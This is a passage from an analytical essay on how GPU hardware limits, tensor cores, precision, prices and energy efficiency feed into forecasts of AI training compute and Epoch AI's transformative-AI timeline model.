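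Rubin has 336 billion transistors, enough for about 249,000 cores at the median limit. With that many cores at 3 nm, the performance equation gives 6.8e14 FLOP/s, about five times Rubin's real speed and well into the upper half of the forecast range. NVIDIA could in principle get much closer to the forecast ceiling without shrinking transistors, but it has little reason to. Non-tensor FP32 performance could therefore level off for lack of demand, and that plateau would look the same in the data as the one Hobbhahn and Besiroglu predicted.

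### What counts as one GPU

The forecast assumes that GPUs stay about the same size. The H100 has a single die, but NVIDIA has since joined two large dies in each Blackwell and Rubin data-centre GPU. AMD's MI455X has eight dies for arithmetic and four more for cache and connections.

Sun and colleagues counted a package as one GPU. Counted that way, NVIDIA's ordinary FP32 performance appears to rise steadily, from 67 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 to 80 for Blackwell Ultra and 130 for Rubin. But Blackwell Ultra and Rubin each have two large dies, so the figures per large die are 67, 40 and 65. Each Rubin die is no faster than the H100's die from 2022, and Rubin's entire gain comes from having a second one. The RTX 5090 reaches 104.8 trillion with a single die, so NVIDIA could have made its AI chips faster at ordinary FP32.

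A per-die comparison would be unfair to AMD, which uses many small dies because they are cheaper to make without defects. Comparing by silicon area would be better, but companies don't always publish that figure.

Software also partly determines what counts as one GPU. AMD lets customers run an MI455X as one, two, four or eight separate GPUs. Chips and Cheese found that the MI455X's two cache dies are less unified than those in earlier AMD chips, because a work group processor can't use the cache on the other die. The MI455X is still one product with one peak speed, but a program that moves a lot of data between its two halves may not run as it would on a single chip.

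Datasets also treat older products differently. NVIDIA's 2014 K80 card had two chips joined by a slow switch. Sun and colleagues' rule counts one of the chips, while *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) counts the whole card.

The performance ceiling the paper forecasts depends on packaging as well as transistors. A manufacturer that puts four large dies in a package can double the speed of a two-die GPU without changing the transistors, as long as it can power and cool the result. A fair test of the 2022 range should therefore report the area of silicon along with the speed.

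### Tensor cores and lower precision

The 2022 model excludes most of the progress that AI companies have paid for since 2017, including the gains from tensor cores. Each of the first tensor cores multiplied two 4-by-4 tables of numbers and added a third in one cycle, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. That takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, while an ordinary core does one of each per cycle.

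From the A100 to Rubin, ordinary FP32 speed rose 6.7-fold and 16-bit tensor speed rose nearly 13-fold, to 4e15 FLOP/s. Rubin is faster still with fewer bits, reaching 1.75e16 FLOP/s at 8 bits and 3.5e16 at 4 bits. Its 4-bit speed is about 270 times its ordinary FP32 speed. NVIDIA's headline figure of 5e16 is for sparse data, in which many of the numbers are zero.

The gains from lower precision will run out sooner than those from better transistors. Speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves, and going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings. Only two more are possible, which would bring each number down to a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues make a similar point about "Huang's law", a popular measure of NVIDIA's progress that mixes formats from 16 bits down to 4. They find it implausible that numbers can keep getting shorter, and put the true rate of progress at close to half the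 rate given by Huang's law.

Tensor cores have also made "FP32" ambiguous. NVIDIA's datasheet lists Rubin at 130 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 and at 400 trillion for FP32 matrix multiplication, which Rubin emulates on tensor cores. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* lists the 400 trillion beside the MI455X's 315 trillion for matrix work. On ordinary cores, however, the MI455X is 2.4 times faster than Rubin.

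Memory has improved more slowly than peak speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size and bandwidth (the rate at which data reach the chip) doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years across NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. The MI455X is a partial exception. Its bandwidth is 2.9 times that of the MI355X, a larger gain than in FP32 speed (2 times) but a smaller one than in 8-bit and 4-bit speed (4 times).

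### Two estimates of how fast GPUs improve

Alongside its hardware table, Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit performance doubles every 2.3 years, with a similar trend at 32 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT found shorter doubling times of 1.43 years for FP16 and 1.67 years for FP32. Over ten years, Epoch's 16-bit trend would produce a 20-fold gain, and the MIT trend for FP16 would produce a 128-fold gain.

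Most of the disagreement is about what to count. Epoch keeps tensor cores in separate series and describes them as an additional improvement. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the fastest unit on each chip. Their FP16 series starts with ordinary FP32 speeds, because early GPUs had no 16-bit hardware, and switches to tensor-core speeds in 2017. Their FP32 series makes the same switch in 2020, using TF32, a tensor-core format that Epoch's table describes as 19-bit. They also cover only NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, arguing that other studies give too much weight to chips that few people use.

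Two chips from Epoch's own table are enough to reproduce both results. NVIDIA's GTX 280 reached 6.2e11 FLOP/s in June 2008, and Blackwell Ultra followed 17.2 years later:

| Speed used for Blackwell Ultra | FLOP/s | Gain over the GTX 280 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 8e13 | 129-fold | 2.5 years |
| TF32, tensor cores | 1.2e15 | 1,900-fold | 1.6 years |
| FP16, tensor cores | 2.5e15 | 4,000-fold | 1.4 years |

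The MIT figures better describe what AI companies gained over this period, but they are riskier to extrapolate because they include the one-time switch to tensor cores. NVIDIA's V100, its first GPU with tensor cores, reached 1.2e14 FLOP/s at 16 bits in 2017, and Rubin reaches 4e15. Performance therefore doubled every 1.8 years, or every 2.2 years per large die, which is close to Epoch's slower trend.

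## Turning the hardware limit into an AI timeline

Turning the forecast's speeds into the costs that AI forecasters use takes a price and a working life:

FLOP per dollar = FLOP/s × seconds of use ÷ price

### The missing price

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu made this conversion in a single sentence. Assuming constant prices and three years of use, they put GPUs at the limit at between 1e22 and 1e23 FLOP per dollar. Three years is about 9.5e7 seconds, so over its life a chip at the bottom of their range would perform:

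1e14 × 9.5e7 ≈ 9.5e21 FLOP

This rounds to their 1e22, but it is the output of the whole card, and they seem to have forgotten to divide by the price. At $5,000 per card, the range is about 2e18 to 2e19 FLOP per dollar. At $30,000, Epoch AI's estimate of what buyers paid for an H100 in 2023, it is about 3e17 to 3e18.

Chip prices have risen too. After inflation, NVIDIA's GB300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. By Epoch AI's measure, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works on, the GB300 is roughly 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computation.

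The missing price matters most when comparing the forecast with Cotra's. In 2020 she assumed that price-performance would double every 2.5 years and level off after about a millionfold gain. An A100 that costs $5,000 and runs for three years delivers 3.7e17 FLOP per dollar. The uncorrected limit is 27,000 to 270,000 times that, which looks roughly compatible with Cotra's millionfold gain, but the corrected limit is only 5 to 50 times the A100's figure.

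The two forecasts agree for a while. Cotra's trend, a doubling every 2.5 years from 2020, gives a 37-fold gain by 2033, the median date for the plateau, which is within the range of 5 to 50. By 2050 the trend gives a 4,100-fold gain, about 110 times more than if progress had stopped in 2033, and it doesn't reach a millionfold until about 2070. Part of the gap exists because Cotra also counted specialised hardware and cheaper production.

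One of the Epoch authors told readers in 2022 that doubling every 2.5 years was probably too optimistic in the long run, though specialised chips or another breakthrough might still shorten the doubling time to two years or less. They had not put their own estimate into Cotra's model because that estimate covers one type of GPU, which manufacturers would probably modify or replace once transistors stopped shrinking.

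### The timeline model that used the forecast

In 2023 Epoch AI published a timeline model that uses the 2022 forecast as an input. It estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, defined as AI that, if widely deployed, would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Epoch AI estimated the amount of computation required using a method called the Direct Approach. It starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error from the model's size and the amount of text used to train it. As the error falls, a human judge needs to read more of the model's writing to tell it from an expert's. Epoch AI estimated how much training a model would need before the judge had to read about a scientific paper's length of text to tell the difference. This gives an upper bound, since developers may find a way to automate good reasoning that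 takes less computation than imitating people. Epoch AI therefore shifted the estimates downwards.

The effective computation available is spending on the largest training run multiplied by FLOP per dollar and by the gain from better algorithms. Spending starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows by 146% to 246% a year until it nears a set share of the world economy. In the baseline, algorithms improve by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so the same result takes 2.5 times less computation each year. Epoch AI took this rate from computer vision, adjusted it for other kinds of AI and set a limit on the total gain.

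FLOP per dollar is where the 2022 forecast comes in:

1. Take the projected speed of top GPUs, including the plateau.
2. Multiply it by a gain from specialisation, which covers changes such as lower precision and better use of memory. The gain grows each year up to a cap of 250-fold.
3. Multiply by the chip's working life, 1.2 / (r + 0.1) years, where r is the yearly growth in speed. At 30% growth a chip lasts three years. At zero growth it lasts twelve, because owners have nothing better to replace it with.
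4. Divide by a price of $5,000.

Nobody could buy an H100 at that price. Epoch AI chose it so that the model would give 4e17 FLOP per dollar in 2023, in line with what large training runs were getting.

These steps are a better guide to rebuilding the model than the formulas in its appendix, which contain errors. As printed, the specialisation formula takes the larger of the trend and the cap instead of the smaller, so every chip would get the full 250-fold gain from the first year. The working-life formula uses the ratio of one year's speed to the previous year's instead of the growth rate. That ratio is 1 when growth stops, so a chip would last 1.1 years instead of twelve. The appendix also has out-of-date inputs. Its growth rate for spending matches the range of 34% to 91% that Epoch AI replaced in October 2023.

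Suppose that chips stop at 1e14 FLOP/s, the bottom of the forecast range, and that specialisation adds nothing. Each then runs for twelve years:

1e14 × 12 × 3.15e7 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 7.6e18 FLOP per dollar

With the full specialisation gain, the result is 1.9e21, about 4,700 times the 2023 figure. If chips initially last three years, that increase combines a factor of 4.7 from faster chips, 4 from longer use and 250 from specialisation. Even at the top of the forecast range, faster chips would contribute a factor of only 47.

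The cap of 250 is therefore more important than the ceiling from "Predicting GPU Performance", but there is little evidence for it. Epoch AI reasoned that Google's first chip for neural networks, the TPU, was 15 to 30 times as fast as GPUs of its time, and that a later version added another factor of ten. It also reasoned that more tensor cores and lower precision might add one or two orders of magnitude. At the median rate in the appendix, specialisation takes 24 years to reach the cap. Until then, chips last a little over three years, even after the plateau, because specialisation counts as growth in speed. Their working life then rises to twelve years.

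In 2023, the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI warned readers not to take these results as its authors' "all-things-considered views". The hardware limit has little effect on the median, which falls a year before the median date for transistors to stop shrinking, 2030. The limit matters in the runs where transformative AI needs far more computation than developers can afford by the early 2030s, which helps explain why 10% of the probability lies after 2084.

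### The limit on energy efficiency

A chip also needs electricity, which the 2023 timeline model leaves out of its costs. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much computation a joule of energy could ever buy. CMOS is the kind of circuit in almost all of today's processors. They divided the energy for one operation into two parts, for switching transistors and for charging the wires between them:

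energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy to switch one transistor, and N is the number of transistors that switch. Each switch charges one wire of length L. C is the wire's capacitance per metre (how much charge each metre takes up per volt), and V is the supply voltage. They also considered current that leaks through idle transistors, but found it negligible.

"Predicting GPU Performance" gives each quantity a range. For Q, it starts from Landauer's limit and allows one or two orders of magnitude more for reliability, since a transistor at the limit would often lose its bit. For N, it counts about 300 transistors in a 4-bit multiplier, about a tenth of which switch at a time, for a minimum of 30. The maximum is 3,000, to allow for control circuits. Wire length ranges from 12.5 to 190 nm and voltage from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts today.

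At the middle of every range (on a logarithmic scale), switching and the wires use similar amounts of energy, about 5.2e-17 and 5.5e-17 joules. Ho and colleagues then drew random values from the ranges many times, and the average result was 4.7e15 FLOP per joule at 4 bits. They assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, which makes the limit 2.9e14 at 16 bits. That is roughly 200 times the H100's efficiency of about 1.4e12. In their summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues give a range of 50- to 1,000-fold for the possible improvement.

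This result depends heavily on the squaring rule. If halving the number of bits only halved the energy per operation, the possible improvement over the H100 would be about 840-fold.

Efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, it would reach 200 times the H100's level in about 2043, with a wider range of 2038 to 2050. The central date is ten years after the median date for the speed plateau. The energy limit is also looser for a single chip. Under the squaring rule, it allows a 700-watt chip about 5e16 FLOP/s in FP32, 50 to 500 times the 2022 ceiling. But efficiency can't keep improving independently of transistor size, because much of the gain from shorter wires requires smaller transistors.

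A developer can get around a limit on one chip's speed by buying more chips, but not a limit on energy efficiency, because each chip needs its own power. Ho and colleagues multiplied their 16-bit efficiency estimate by the world's primary energy use in 2021, about 5e20 joules, and got an upper bound of around 1e35 FLOP a year. That is about ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4, so the limit on energy efficiency alone won't soon stop training runs from growing.

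The hardware limit sets a minimum cost for computation. In 2023 US industry paid about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, so a dollar bought 3.6e7 joules. Even if the chip itself were free, a dollar would buy at most 1e22 FLOP at 16 bits, or 2.6e21 in FP32, on a chip at the median limit. The uncorrected figure of 1e22 to 1e23 FLOP per dollar for FP32 exceeds what the electricity cost alone would allow.

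Electricity is still a small part of the cost of a GPU. Ho and colleagues put it at about $3,000 over five years for an H100 that sold for $30,000. But in the timeline model's plateau case, a 700-watt card running for twelve years would use about $7,400 of electricity, more than its assumed price of $5,000. Counting electricity would cut the card's FLOP per dollar by 60%.

### How much a plateau would slow AI now

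*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computation used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Larger supercomputers contributed more to this growth than better chips did.

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch estimate that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter across the industry grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. They count 8-bit operations, so their figures include the tensor-core gains that the 2022 forecast excludes. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for NVIDIA's Rubin chips.

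Epoch AI found that the performance buyers got per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The older trend for machine-learning GPUs was a little slower, at about 40% a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 gives 1.68, so spending must have grown by roughly 68% a year.

If price-performance stopped improving tomorrow and spending kept growing at its current rate, the amount of computing power sold would grow 1.68-fold a year, doubling every 16 months instead of every nine. After five years, quarterly sales of computing power would be 13 times today's level instead of 98 times. Across the confidence interval, the 13-fold figure ranges from 8 to 21.

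This is a worst case for the chips, since price-performance could still improve after transistors stop shrinking. NVIDIA could accept a lower margin, for example, or buyers could move to cheaper custom chips. Google's TPU v6e already delivers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, although the comparison favors Google because it uses Google's procurement cost and NVIDIA's selling price.

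It is optimistic about spending, however. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, and thirteen times that would be over a tenth of the world economy. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page showed the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Individual developers can grow faster than the industry for a time by taking a larger share of its chips, but they can't keep doing so once they have most of them. Anthropic's spending on computing has risen about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

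If chips stopped improving, better algorithms would make up for some of the loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. He reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Without a 1.49-fold contribution from chips, it would still fall 3.4- to 6.7-fold a year.

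The table includes gains from better algorithms of 2.5-fold a year, the baseline rate in Epoch's timeline model. "Effective computation" is computing power sold multiplied by the gain from algorithms. In the last two rows, spending grows only as fast as the world economy, which expands 1.9% a year in the same model.

| Yearly growth in spending | Price-performance | Yearly growth in effective computation | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
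|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68-fold | Keeps improving | 6.3-fold | 3.8 |
| 1.68-fold | Flat | 4.2-fold | 4.8 |
| 1.9% | Keeps improving | 3.8-fold | 5.2 |
| 1.9% | Flat | 2.6-fold | 7.3 |

A chip plateau would delay a 1,000-fold gain by about one year if spending is still growing fast, and by about two years if that growth has slowed. The longer delay could well apply to a plateau in the 2030s, because spending can't outgrow the economy for long.

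These delays are probably too short, because the table assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate however much computation researchers have. According to Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, many new algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Researchers also need computation to find out which ideas work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times research computation to the power of 0.45. Five years of flat price-performance would leave researchers with about a seventh of the computation they would otherwise have had, which in this model makes their progress about 60% slower if labour stays the same.
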